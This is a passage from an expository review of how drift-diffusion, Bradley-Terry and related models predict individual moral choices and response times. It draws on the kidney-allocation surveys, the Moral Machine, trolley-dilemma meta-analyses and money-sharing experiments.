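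The basic model predicts that both answers to a question have the same distribution of decision times, because the reversed sequences from the derivation take exactly as long as the originals. When participant 14 goes against their own weights and picks Patient B, the decision should take 3.0 seconds on average, the same as when they pick A. The model therefore doesn't allow the unusual answer to be faster on average, as it would be if it came from hasty slips, or slower, as it would be if it came from long hesitation. According to Krajbich, researchers rarely observed identical distributions in practice, and they considered this a problem with the model until the psychologist Roger Ratcliff modified it in 1978.

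### Relaxing the assumptions

Ratcliff's modification lets the drift vary from one trial to the next. Suppose participant 14's drift on the running example is 1 on half of the occasions and 0 on the other half, perhaps because they sometimes give more weight to the dependent. The average is still 0.5. When the drift is 1, they almost always choose A, taking 1.9 seconds on average. When it is 0, they choose at random and take 4 seconds on average. Nearly all the choices of B occur when the drift is 0, so B takes 3.9 seconds on average and A takes 2.6. The overall probability of choosing A also falls, from 0.881 to 0.741.

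Variable drift brings the model closer to Thurstone's, in which a person's reaction to the same item fluctuates between occasions. If the drift followed a bell curve and there were no noise within a decision, the choice probabilities would follow a cumulative Gaussian curve exactly. A model with both variable drift and noise within a decision has two sources of inconsistency, a value that changes between occasions and noise in applying it. A researcher might want to interpret these very differently.

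A starting bias means that the evidence starts closer to one answer's boundary. Suppose participant 14 faces two equally good patients and the evidence starts at 0.5 towards the left. They choose the left patient 62.5% of the time, taking 3.3 seconds on average, and the right patient 37.5% of the time, taking 4.6 seconds. A constant drift towards the left could produce the same percentages, but the two answers would then take equally long. The distinction matters because a starting bias reflects a tendency that exists before the person has considered either patient, such as a habit of repeating the last response. The starting point can also vary at random between trials. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that this variation produces *fast* errors because most of them happen when the evidence starts close to the wrong boundary and has only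 a short way to go.

Collapsing boundaries move closer together over time, so a person accepts weaker evidence the longer they deliberate. The log-odds derived earlier depend on the distance between the boundaries when the evidence reaches one of them, so slower choices are less consistent with the person's utilities. If participant 14's boundary has fallen from 2 to 1 after five seconds, decisions made at that moment favour A with probability 0.731, compared with 0.881 for decisions made at the start. Collapsing boundaries also shorten the longest deliberations. If the cautious boundary of 4 stayed fixed, about 1.2% of decisions between equally good patients would take more than a minute, even though further thought couldn't reveal a better patient.

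Such boundaries can be rational. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, model a person who doesn't know the utilities and loses a fixed amount of utility for each second of thought. If the evidence still doesn't clearly favour either option after a long time, the two are probably close in value, so it makes sense to settle for less evidence. In this model quick choices are more often correct than slow ones, which Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki say matches the data better than the classical version does.

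However, the evidence from perceptual tasks mostly favours constant boundaries. *Time-varying decision boundaries* cites one meta-analysis of eight studies that favoured constant boundaries overall and another in which they fitted better in five of six experiments. According to its own calculations, the best boundaries fall appreciably only when some decisions are extremely difficult. Random pairs of patients will include a few near-ties, so the perceptual results may not carry over to the kidney task.

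In attention-dependent models, the drift changes with where the person is looking. The version that Krajbich and two colleagues proposed in 2010 gives less weight to the option the person isn't looking at. Participant 14 scores Patient A at 6.6 and Patient B at 4.6. If the unattended patient's score is halved, the drift is (6.6 − 2.3)/4 = 1.08 while the participant looks at A and (3.3 − 4.6)/4 = −0.33 while they look at B. The evidence moves towards B whenever they look at B, even though they favour A, so a layout that draws the eye to one side of the screen can change the choice. The absolute scores also matter, because adding 10 points to both patients changes the two drifts to 2.33 and −1.58, whereas it makes no difference in the Bradley-Terry model. Estimating the effect of attention properly requires a record of the person's gaze, which participant 14's data row doesn't include.

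These additions make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. For example, collapsing boundaries and drift that varies between trials both make people slow when they choose against their own utilities, so slow errors alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible. The basic model for the kidney task has seven parameters: five feature weights, a boundary and a non-decision time. Adding a starting bias and random variation in drift, starting point and non-decision time would raise the total to eleven, which a researcher would have to estimate from about 330 answers per person.

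### Can data rule out every model of this kind?

A drift-diffusion model may fit badly only because the researcher chose the wrong boundary. In *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) therefore test whether one person's answers to one question could come from a drift-diffusion model with *any* boundary, including one that changes over time. The test covers models with a fixed, non-zero drift and no starting bias.

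Let p(t) be the probability of choosing the more popular option among decisions that end at time t. With s = 1, Fudenberg and colleagues show that only one drift and one boundary could have produced the data:

drift = √( average of (2p(t) − 1) × ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) / (2 × mean decision time) )

boundary at time t = ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) / (2 × drift)

In the running example, p(t) is 0.881 for every t and the mean decision time is 3.05 seconds. From these values, the formulas correctly return a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2.

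This candidate always reproduces the choice probabilities, because its boundary can take whatever shape they require, so the test relies on the decision times. A drift and a boundary together imply a complete distribution of decision times, and if the observed distribution differs, no model in the class generated the data. The class also excludes anyone whose quick answers favour Patient A and whose slow answers favour Patient B, because the boundary can't be negative. Averages are not enough for the test, because a researcher who knew only that participant 14 chose A 88% of the time and took 3.05 seconds on average could always find a constant boundary that matched both numbers.

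Fudenberg and colleagues also derive conditions that apply across questions. The order of the options must not matter, the boundary must be the same for every pair, and the drift for A against C must equal the drift for A against B plus the drift for B against C. The last condition is the diffusion model's version of the Bradley-Terry rule that utility gaps add up. But Fudenberg and colleagues' statistical test covers only a single pair.

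They tried the test on simulated data. Each data set contained 1,000 answers to one question, and they repeated each simulation 500 times. Some data sets came from a drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary, and others came from a Poisson process, in which the chance of answering in the next instant doesn't depend on how much time has passed. They set the Poisson process's choice probability and mean response time to match those of the diffusion model. The table shows how often the test rejected the diffusion model at the 5% significance level, depending on how flexible a boundary the researcher allowed.

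| Boundary estimate | Rejections when the diffusion model was true | Rejections when the Poisson process was true |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.8% | 100% |
| Based on a straight line | 6.0% | 98.0% |
| One change of slope | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| Two changes of slope | 10.6% | 28.2% |

The test works well with a simple boundary, but with the most flexible one it rejected the true model about twice as often as it should and failed to reject the false model nearly three quarters of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues describe its power against the Poisson process as good, which is generous for the last row. With only 250 answers and the most flexible boundary, the test rejected the true model 16.8% of the time.

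A rejection would also not rule out the extended models, because the class excludes starting bias and drift that varies between trials. The theory allows a fixed non-decision time, but Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that a variable one can't be identified without further assumptions about the boundary. Non-decision time includes reading time, which surely varies in the kidney task.

The amount of data needed is the larger obstacle for moral judgement. With at most twenty answers per person to any one kidney question, a researcher would have to pool fifty participants to reach 1,000 answers. But people with different values have different drifts, so the pooled data could fail the test even if every participant followed the model. Testing the model without pooling would require one participant to answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering their earlier answers.

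## How accurately do the models predict one person's moral choices?

A researcher can test a model's predictions on questions that are all different, without collecting hundreds of answers to any one of them. On the kidney task, both standard models can predict nearly nine in ten of a person's held-out choices, and so can several general-purpose methods that are not designed to describe how people think.

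Cousins and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fitted each model separately to 15 participants in the kidney survey's smaller study and 40 in the larger one. The smaller study described patients by child dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and past serious crimes. They removed the questions that the survey deliberately repeated. This left random pairs of patients, with an average of about 383 answers per person in the smaller study and somewhat fewer in the larger one. They also simulated five choosers who followed known rules and gave 1,000 answers each.

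| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | not run |
| "Bradley-Terry" | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model (their own) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

These accuracies are held-out averages over the 20 random splits. For the real participants, each has a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, and one point is about one choice in a test of a hundred. For someone who only wants predictions, the choice among the leading models hardly matters.

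The drift-diffusion model used response times as well as choices, but predicted choices no better than logistic regression did. This isn't very surprising, because its drift was a weighted sum of features. Response times could therefore improve the predictions only by improving the estimates of the weights, and a couple of hundred choices may already be enough to estimate those well. Cousins and colleagues scored the model on choices alone, so the 88% figure doesn't measure whether it reproduced the response times.

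### Why did Bradley-Terry score only 78%?

In the larger study, the table's rows for Bradley-Terry and logistic regression are 11 points apart, even though the two models should be equivalent. A Bradley-Terry model that uses a weighted sum of features is the same as logistic regression on feature differences, which is what Cousins and colleagues used. The gap must come from how they implemented the model labelled "Bradley-Terry".

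According to their appendix, they built that row with *choix*, a Python library for analysing comparisons between items, and used a two-layer neural network to score the patients. The library's description doesn't mention neural networks, and the appendix doesn't explain how they combined the library with the network.

Flexibility is a poor explanation on its own, even though a flexible network may overfit by learning the noise in about 230 training answers. The ordinary neural network in the table reached 86% on the same participants.

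Another possibility is that the library first estimated a separate utility for each distinct patient, and the network then learned to reproduce those utilities from the features. The smaller study allows 81 distinct patients, so each would appear six or seven times in a typical person's training data. Boerstler and colleagues' count of possible pairs implies 2,400 patients in the larger study, so most would never appear. (Cousins and colleagues list coarser feature values, which would allow 405 patients, each appearing about once.) A single win or loss gives very little information about a patient's utility. This would explain why the "Bradley-Terry" row matches logistic regression in the smaller study and falls behind in the larger one.

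That is a conjecture the paper doesn't settle, but Cousins and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check by rerunning it. Whatever the cause, the 78% applies to one implementation. The logistic regression's 90% and 89% are the fair figures for a Bradley-Terry model with weighted-sum utilities.

Implementation seems to matter for other models too. Boerstler and colleagues' random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, averaged 91% and 89% for individual participants in the two studies, compared with 86% and 85% in the table. The repeated questions can't account for much of this difference. In the larger study they made up about a fifth of the questions, and participants gave their usual answer to them about 93% of the time, so including them would add less than two points. The inputs may matter more, because Boerstler and colleagues gave their forests the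 differences between the patients as well as the raw values. A tree given only the raw values needs many splits to approximate each difference.

### Editing features before combining them

Cousins and colleagues wanted a model that resembles how people decide. Interviewees had described shortcuts that a weighted sum of the raw numbers can't express, such as caring only whether a patient has any dependents. In the two-stage model, the person first edits each feature and then combines the edited values.

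Suppose a participant gives 1 point for having any dependents, 1 point for having waited at least five years, and 0.1 points per year of life gained. In the running example, Patient A scores 2 and Patient B scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If B had three dependents and had waited seven years, B would still score 3.

Cousins and colleagues derive this kind of model from five axioms about choice probabilities:

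- Complementarity: the order of the options doesn't matter, so P(A over B) = 1 − P(B over A).
- Weak transitivity: P(A over C) is a continuous function of P(A over B) and P(B over C), and the same function works for any three patients.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient over whom the person would choose the first with exactly that probability.
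- Noninteractive compositionality: suppose B differs from A in one feature, C differs from A in another, and D has both changes. P(A over D) then follows from P(A over B) and P(A over C).
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: this is the same rule, except that it exempts certain features, which may alter how the others count.

They emphasise that these axioms are weaker than the classical ones, and that weak transitivity by itself doesn't assume a single underlying utility. Taken together, though, the first three are strong. Cousins and colleagues prove that they imply

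P(A over B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

where h gives each patient a single number and σ is a symmetrical S-shaped curve. In other words, there must be some scale on which preferences add up. The curve can be logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model, or Gaussian, as in Thurstone's, but the axioms rule out cycles just as firmly as those models do.

The fourth axiom then makes h a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. If those functions are straight lines and σ is logistic, the result is logistic regression. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth allows one of a patient's features to change how the others count. The derivation is an idealisation, because codomain span can't hold exactly in the kidney survey. A patient in the smaller study has only 80 possible rivals, and so at most 80 different probabilities against them.

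Cousins and colleagues learned a score for every value of every feature and required the scores to move in one direction as the feature increased. For the real participants, they let one feature alter the effects of the others, and chose that feature using a held-out fifth of the training data. The version in the table uses a logistic curve and gives each patient one utility, so it is also a Bradley-Terry model, with a more flexible formula for the utility.

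The flexible model predicted real people's choices no more accurately than logistic regression in the smaller study, and only one percentage point more accurately in the larger one. It did better with the simulated choosers, whose rules contained the shortcuts it was designed to find, and it also needed fewer training answers to reach high accuracy with them.

### One real participant and two simulated ones

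The main argument for the two-stage model is therefore what it reveals about a person's reasoning. Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with P4, a participant in the smaller study. The fitted model suggests that P4 cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about past crimes. Going from no dependents to one made much more difference than going from one to two. Years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. For some numbers of dependents, life gained and drinking also worked as thresholds.

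A logistic regression for P4 identified the two most important features and the unimportant one, but none of the thresholds or interactions. It was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the two-stage model and 70% for a decision tree. The two-stage model's lead over logistic regression amounts to two or three choices in a test of about 115, and its accuracy varied by about 5 points between random splits. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence for P4's thresholds. The thresholds might be real, and they resemble what interviewees said about themselves, but the model could also have fitted them to noise. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretations need testing with users.

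Simulated choosers avoid this difficulty because their rules are known. One of them, DM1, gives a patient one point for gaining more years than the other patient, one for having dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points and picks the patient who is then ahead on points. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependent and after six years of waiting. It predicted 76% of DM1's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree.

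This is good evidence that the method can find thresholds when they exist. DM1's rule for years gained is a harder case because it breaks the weak transitivity axiom. A patient who would gain 25 years gets one point over a patient who would gain 20, who gets one point over a patient who would gain 10. The 25-year patient also gets only one point over the 10-year patient, so all three preferences have probability 0.841. With dependents and waiting time, however, two one-point leads add up to a two-point lead, which has probability 0.977. No single function can map the same pair of probabilities, 0.841 and 0.841, to both 0.841 and 0.977.

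Another simulated chooser, DM5, picks whichever patient is ahead on more features. That rule can produce cycles, which the two-stage model excludes by design. DM5 was the only one of the five for which the two-stage model didn't outperform the competing models.

### What can 13 choices support?

Most surveys don't get hundreds of answers from each person. A typical session on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, has 13 questions. In each, a car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses whether it should stay on course or swerve, which decides who dies. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried to predict individual visitors' answers from so little data.

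They predict choices with a Bradley-Terry model in which each outcome's score is a weighted sum of its features. They first describe each outcome by the characters it spares, drawn from twenty kinds, and by details such as whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light. They then convert these into 18 broader features, so an old man counts towards "old" and a female doctor towards both "female" and "doctor".

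Kim and colleagues' important addition is a hierarchy. They assume that each person's 18 weights come from a bell curve around their group's average weights, and they estimate the group's averages, its spread and each person's weights together. They also estimate correlations between weights. If people who give high priority to infants also tend to give high priority to pregnant women, one answer about an infant helps estimate a person's weights for both.

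For the test, they sampled 10,000 people and took each person's first 13 answers. They trained on the first eight and predicted the other five, using groups of 4 to 128 people. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

- a single set of weights for everyone, based on the individual characters;
- a single set for everyone, based on the broader features;
- separate weights for each person, with no information from the group.

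The hierarchical model predicted best, and its accuracy rose as the groups grew. The two models with shared weights also improved with larger groups, but the model with separate weights didn't, because other people's answers had no effect on it. Kim and colleagues plot these accuracies without stating them as percentages, so the plot shows how the models ranked and how accuracy changed with group size, but the results can't be compared with the kidney figures.

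The separate model had little chance of predicting well, because eight answers can't determine 18 weights. Unless the eight comparisons are linearly dependent, some set of weights will reproduce any eight answers perfectly. Maximum likelihood would then make the weights infinite, as it does for a perfectly consistent kidney participant. Only the prior assumption about which weights are plausible prevents this. In the hierarchical model, that assumption comes from other people's answers. A group of 128 supplies 1,024 training answers, which is enough for a useful estimate of the average weights.

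A simplified case with one weight shows how the group affects the prediction for an individual. Suppose the weight is the utility gap in favour of saving a young person over an old one, and the group's weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone faces this choice twice and saves the old person both times. Their most probable weight is about 0.67, so the model still gives a probability of 0.66 that they would save the young person next time. In a more divided group with a standard deviation of 2, the same two answers would lower the weight to about −1.06 and the probability to 0.26.

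That is a sensible way to predict, since two answers could easily be flukes. But in the first group, a person with an unusual view would look much like everybody else until they had answered many more questions. Thirteen choices can support a good guess about a person when combined with what similar people chose, but they are too few to describe that person's values without relying on the group. They also can't show how well the model fits any one person, because with only five test questions, one lucky guess raises accuracy by 20 percentage points.

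### How much room is left above 90%?

Easy pairs can inflate an accuracy figure such as 90% for individual models as well as pooled ones. Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the larger study's repeated questions to be uncontroversial, and over 99% of answers to each favoured the same patient.

The models in the table could differ a great deal on the pairs where a person's particular values matter and still have overall scores within a few points of each other. Suppose any reasonable model can predict 70% of random pairs with 99% accuracy because they are easy. A model that guesses on the remaining 30% would score 84% overall, and one that gets 70% of them right would score 90%. Reporting accuracy separately for close and easy pairs would show any such difference, although the researcher would need to define "close" without using the model under test.

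How consistently people answer limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. If a participant chooses Patient A 88% of the time on a repeated question, a model that always predicts A will be right 88% of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better. The limit for a whole test is the average of these percentages over its questions. In the larger study, participants gave their own more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time on contested questions and over 99% of the time on uncontroversial ones, so a test with equal numbers of each would have a limit of about 93%. Nobody has measured the limit for the random pairs, because participants generally saw each pair only once, but a model at 89% or 90% may already be close to it.

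By the same reasoning, the 76% accuracy for DM1 might be nearly as good as possible. Even someone who knew DM1's rule exactly would predict only 84% of the choices where one patient led by one point, and half of those where the patients tied.

The limit applies to predictions that depend only on the two patients. A model that also uses the time of day or the previous answer could exceed it if these affect the choice. Sheraz and colleagues list response time and local time among their inputs, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to their models.

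### Equal accuracy, different probabilities

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a prediction is. Forecasts of 51% and 99% for Patient A both count as correct if the person chooses A. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 88% of the choices it predicts with probability 0.88 turn out as predicted. Accuracy can't detect poor calibration, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number can change the probabilities but never changes which patient has the higher utility.

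Suppose participant 14's true probability of choosing Patient A is 0.881, and three models have the right ratios between the weights but differ in the overall size of the weights. The last column gives the log loss, which is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the choice the person made). Lower is better, and a model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

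| Fitted weights | Predicted probability of A | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true size | 0.731 | 88% | 0.43 |
| True size | 0.881 | 88% | 0.37 |
| Twice the true size | 0.982 | 88% | 0.49 |

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average negative log-likelihood of the held-out choices. It penalises overconfidence heavily and would be the natural way to compare models built to predict probabilities. Cousins and colleagues trained one version of their two-stage model by minimising log loss, but they report only accuracy for the held-out choices. Boerstler and colleagues' check on raw feature values used pseudo-R², a measure of fit usually based on the log-likelihood. Kim and colleagues compared their predicted probabilities with response times, but not with how often people swerved.

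Sheraz and colleagues also report F1 and AUC. AUC normally measures how well a model's scores rank the cases, so it uses more information than accuracy does. But in their results, AUC is within a tenth of a point of accuracy for every model. This would be very unlikely if they had calculated AUC from probabilities, so they probably calculated it from the final yes-or-no predictions. In that case, it adds almost no information beyond accuracy.

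A calibration curve would show where the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. To make one, the researcher groups the held-out choices by predicted probability and plots the observed frequency in each group. None of the four studies presents one among its main results. The curve for one kidney participant would be rough, because dividing a hundred test choices into ten groups leaves only about ten in each. A group with a true rate of 88% could easily show 7 out of 10 or 10 out of 10. Combining the 40 participants in the larger study would give a smoother curve from around 4,000 choices. But if the model were overconfident for half the participants and underconfident for the rest, the combined curve could still look perfect.

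Posterior predictive checks are better suited to questions like those about P4. The researcher simulates many complete sets of answers from the fitted model, allowing for uncertainty in the weights, and checks whether a pattern in the real answers also appears in the simulated ones. For P4, the pattern could be how often P4 chooses the patient with more life to gain, counted separately for pairs where both patients have dependents and pairs where neither does. If P4 ignored life gained for patients with dependents, the two frequencies would differ more in the real answers than in answers simulated from a weighted sum. This larger difference would be much more direct evidence of an interaction than a two-point difference in accuracy.

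## Do people take longer over moral choices that are close?

The drift-diffusion model also predicts response times, which held-out accuracy doesn't test. Its simplest prediction, shared with other evidence-accumulation models, is that people take longer to choose when the utility gap is small. Studies of moral choice have mostly found this pattern, including the kidney survey, where unstable answers tended to be slower. It is harder to show that closeness causes the delay. A well-known rival explanation is that slow moral answers come from people reasoning their way past a gut reaction.

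### Response times on the Moral Machine

Kim and colleagues checked the prediction with their model of choices about self-driving cars. They sampled 1,727 respondents from the United States, who had made 22,451 judgements (13 each), and estimated each person's weights. For each judgement, they calculated the probability p that the person would make the car swerve, and defined the certainty of the decision as |p − 0.5|, which ranges from 0, when both choices are equally likely, to 0.5. They dropped answers that took more than 120 seconds, because visitors to the website could walk away and come back.

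In Kim and colleagues' plot, people answered more quickly on average when the model was more certain. The response times weren't used to estimate the weights, so the procedure didn't guarantee this pattern. But the researchers report no correlation, slope or significance test, so the strength of the relation is unknown. They also didn't compare the shape of the curve with the one a diffusion model predicts, which would have been a more demanding test. With participant 14's parameters, a diffusion model predicts that the mean decision time falls by only a second, from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds, as certainty rises from 0 to 0.38, and then by another 1.1 seconds as certainty rises to 0.48.

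They also don't report controlling for other influences on response time. Some people answer all questions quickly. A scenario with ten characters takes longer to read than one with two, and the number of characters also affects the utility gap. Visitors may speed up as they get used to the questions.

A probability near 0.5 could also mean either that a visitor is torn or that the model hasn't learned the visitor's preference. Each person gave only 13 answers, so their estimated weights depend heavily on what other people chose. Someone who firmly believes in protecting passengers might answer at once even when the model's probability is near 0.5. Errors like this would usually weaken the relation between closeness and response time rather than create it, so the real relation could be stronger than it appears in the plot.

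### Greene's two-systems account

The rival explanation comes from research on trolley dilemmas. In the footbridge version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge onto the track. Psychologists call pushing the utilitarian answer, because fewer people die, and refusing the deontological answer, because it follows a rule against killing. These labels describe the answers, so a person who would push need not accept utilitarianism. People who favour pushing usually take longer to answer than people who oppose it.

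In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing the man provokes an immediate emotional reaction against it, which a person has to override by reasoning to give the utilitarian answer. On this sequential two-systems account, utilitarian answers are slow because they need this extra step, even if the choice isn't close.

Greene and colleagues later tested the idea by giving some participants a second task. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes how each dilemma appeared on the screen one character at a time above a moving stream of digits. The second task was to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* reports that this slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. This is better evidence than a plain difference in times, because the experimenters changed how much attention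 people had to spare.

Attempts to change people's answers have given mixed results. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* found that people gave fewer utilitarian answers to high-conflict dilemmas when they had little time. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* found no significant difference between 543 people under time pressure (48.6% utilitarian answers) and 559 who had to wait before answering (45.3%). Researchers were still debating in 2025 whether mental load affects moral judgments, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* notes.

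### Matching people with dilemmas

The raw difference in times could have a simpler cause, since people tend to give uncommon answers slowly, whatever those answers are. If someone with participant 14's boundary faced five dilemmas in which refusing was ahead by 4 points and five in which the two answers were tied, their refusals would take 2.6 seconds on average and their utilitarian answers 3.9 seconds, because nearly all the utilitarian answers would come from the ties. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for evidence of an override, even though the process doesn't include one.

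A fair test therefore has to compare the two answers where a person is equally likely to give either. Participants in the existing experiments had usually answered each dilemma only once, so nobody could observe that point directly. Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, estimated it with a formula from educational testing:

P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

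A is a person's general tendency to give utilitarian answers, and D is how strongly a dilemma discourages such answers. In a school test, A would be the pupil's ability and D the difficulty of the question. The probability of a utilitarian answer follows the Bradley-Terry curve, with A − D as the utility gap between the two answers. For someone with A = 1, a dilemma with D = 1 is an even choice, and one with D = −1 gets a utilitarian answer with probability 0.881.

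Raw percentages wouldn't identify the close choices. A dilemma may split a group evenly only because most of its members rarely give utilitarian answers. Someone who gives them half the time would then easily say yes to it. The Rasch model can allow for this because it estimates each person's tendency to give utilitarian answers together with each dilemma's tendency to elicit them.

If utilitarian answers require an override, they should be slower than other answers even when A equals D. Baron and colleagues proposed instead that the two considerations compete from the start. On this conflict model, response times should peak where A equals D, and both answers should take equally long there. In five existing data sets, response times did peak at that point, and four of the five showed no clear difference between the answers there.

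### The 26-study meta-analysis

*Meta-analysis of response-time tests*, by Baron and Gürçay, extended the comparison to 24 data sets, and to 26 in the final version. Most had about ten dilemmas per condition. Some dilemmas were gruesome and far-fetched, such as dropping a cinder block on a worker to stop him from setting off an explosion. Others were more realistic, such as starting small fires in a redwood forest to prevent a large one. A third group set a good outcome against a rule, such as whether to lie under oath to save an innocent person from conviction. None of the original researchers had collected the data to test either model, which reduces the risk that they published only convenient results.

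For each data set, Baron and Gürçay fitted the equation

log(response time) = b₀ + b₁(A − D) + b₂U + b₃(A − D)U

where U is 1 for a utilitarian answer and −1 for a deontological one. The coefficient b₂ captures any difference between the answers when A equals D, so the override account requires it to be positive. Across the 26 data sets it averaged 0.0008, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.019. Even at the top of that interval, utilitarian answers would be only about 4% slower. Individual studies differed more than chance would predict, with some favouring the override account and others showing the reverse, but the excess variation disappeared when Baron and Gürçay removed one outlier.

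The coefficient b₃ was strongly negative. As A − D rose, utilitarian answers became faster and deontological answers slower, as we would expect if people take longer to give answers that are unlikely under the model.

The coefficient b₁ was unexpectedly positive, averaging 0.015 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.026), so each extra point of A − D went with times about 1.5% longer. If only closeness mattered, times would fall equally on both sides of the matching point and b₁ would be zero. Baron and Gürçay attributed the result to differences between people. Those with a stronger utilitarian tendency took longer over both answers, whereas the difficulty of the dilemma had no clear effect of its own. Because slower people give more utilitarian answers, these answers can be slower overall without being slower at the matching point.

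Baron and Gürçay then asked whether a diffusion model could produce the whole pattern. In their best simulation, the drift is proportional to A − D, so it is zero when A equals D. The boundary also rises with A − D, which corresponds to more utilitarian people wanting more evidence before giving either answer. This fits other research by Baron and colleagues, which found that people who give utilitarian answers also tend to spend longer on logic and arithmetic problems. Letting the starting point depend on A − D didn't improve the match.

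The drift in the simulation also had to vary from trial to trial, because with a fixed drift the two answers take equally long at every value of A − D. This variation could reflect estimation error rather than changes in people's values. An estimate of someone's tendency from about ten answers contains a lot of error, so dilemmas with the same estimated A − D will have different true gaps, and the unlikely answers will come mostly from those with smaller true gaps. Baron and Gürçay chose the parameters by trying several combinations, not by fitting them to individuals or studies, so the simulation shows only that a diffusion model can produce the pattern, not that it describes any one participant.

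The Rasch model is also crude because it puts all the dilemmas in the same order of difficulty for everyone, although one person may recoil more from lying under oath and another from starting fires. Baron and Gürçay accept that its assumptions are "surely false" but expect them to distort the results most at the extremes, far from the matching point. Such errors would blur the peak, but there is no obvious reason they would hide a delay in utilitarian answers specifically.

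The equal times count against the simplest form of Greene's account, in which reasoning starts only when the intuition has finished. Greene never insisted on that form, but the equal times also count against a version in which the two start together and the intuition gains strength faster, because utilitarian answers would still be slower at the matching point. The equal times are consistent with a theory in which the two processes take equally long, even if only one of them needs much attention. Baron and Gürçay suggest that such a theory could explain some of the effects of mental load, and add that load seems to affect dilemmas differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

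### What can one slow answer show?

Suppose participant 14 spends more than 7.7 seconds deciding between two patients, not counting reading time. With the usual boundary of 2, this would happen about 12% of the time if the patients were tied and 5% of the time if the gap were 2, so the slow answer is weak evidence of a close call. If the participant were twice as careful, with a boundary of 4, 7.7 seconds would be the average decision time at a gap of 2. The evidence is weaker still if a researcher can't separate reading time from decision time.

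The explanations do predict different patterns over many answers.

| Reason for a slow answer | Pattern over many answers | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | Both answers are slower when the gap is small | Measure the gap without using the response times |
| Careful reading | Longer questions take more time at every gap | Start the clock after people have read the text |
| Caution | The person is slower but more consistent | Estimate the boundary from choices and times together |
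| Overridden intuition | One answer is slower than the other at the same gap | Compare the answers where both are equally likely |

Even a difference in the last comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a starting bias towards refusing would also make refusals faster than utilitarian answers at the matching point, without any second system.

In *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, Cohen and Quinlan (2025) used a design that separates several of these causes. On each trial, one person was about to be killed, and the participant could save them only if another person died instead. The researchers already had ratings of how much other people valued each potential victim, on a scale where a chimpanzee was worth 1,000. For each pair, they calculated how far the two sets of ratings overlapped. A large overlap meant a close choice, and the measure did not use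 the participants' choices or response times.

Cohen and Quinlan removed most of the reading time from the response times by first showing the dilemma with symbols in place of the two victims. Participants had 150 milliseconds per word to read this text, timed by a bar on the screen, before the victims' descriptions appeared. Cohen and Quinlan also fitted an accumulation model with separate parameters for caution and for a bias towards doing nothing.

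Mean response time rose roughly in a straight line with overlap. Overlap explained 88% of the variation in mean response time in the first experiment (74 participants analysed) and 85% in the second (62 analysed). These figures describe ten averages, one for each level of overlap. Each average combines many answers, so overlap would explain far less of the variation in single answers. The ratings also came from other people, on the assumption that everyone values the victims in much the same way. The experiments are therefore good evidence that close choices are slower on average, but they don't test whether a person slows down when the options are close *for that person*.

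### Altruistic choices

Experiments on sharing money come closer to that test, because each participant makes many similar choices and the researcher can estimate a separate utility for each person. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, had 25 people make 70 choices between a selfish division of money and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but this does not necessarily mean that selfishness is intuitive, because participants also chose selfishly more often, 64% of the time. The more often someone chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones. When the researchers controlled for each person's estimated utility gap between the two options, choices with a smaller gap took longer, and the difference in time between selfish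 and generous choices was no longer significant.

Krajbich and colleagues then showed that changing the stakes changed which answer was slow. In a public goods game, four players each receive 40 units of money and decide how many to contribute to the group. In an earlier study, every contributed unit paid each player 0.5 units, and quicker players contributed more. The earlier researchers took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play with that return and two others.

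| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

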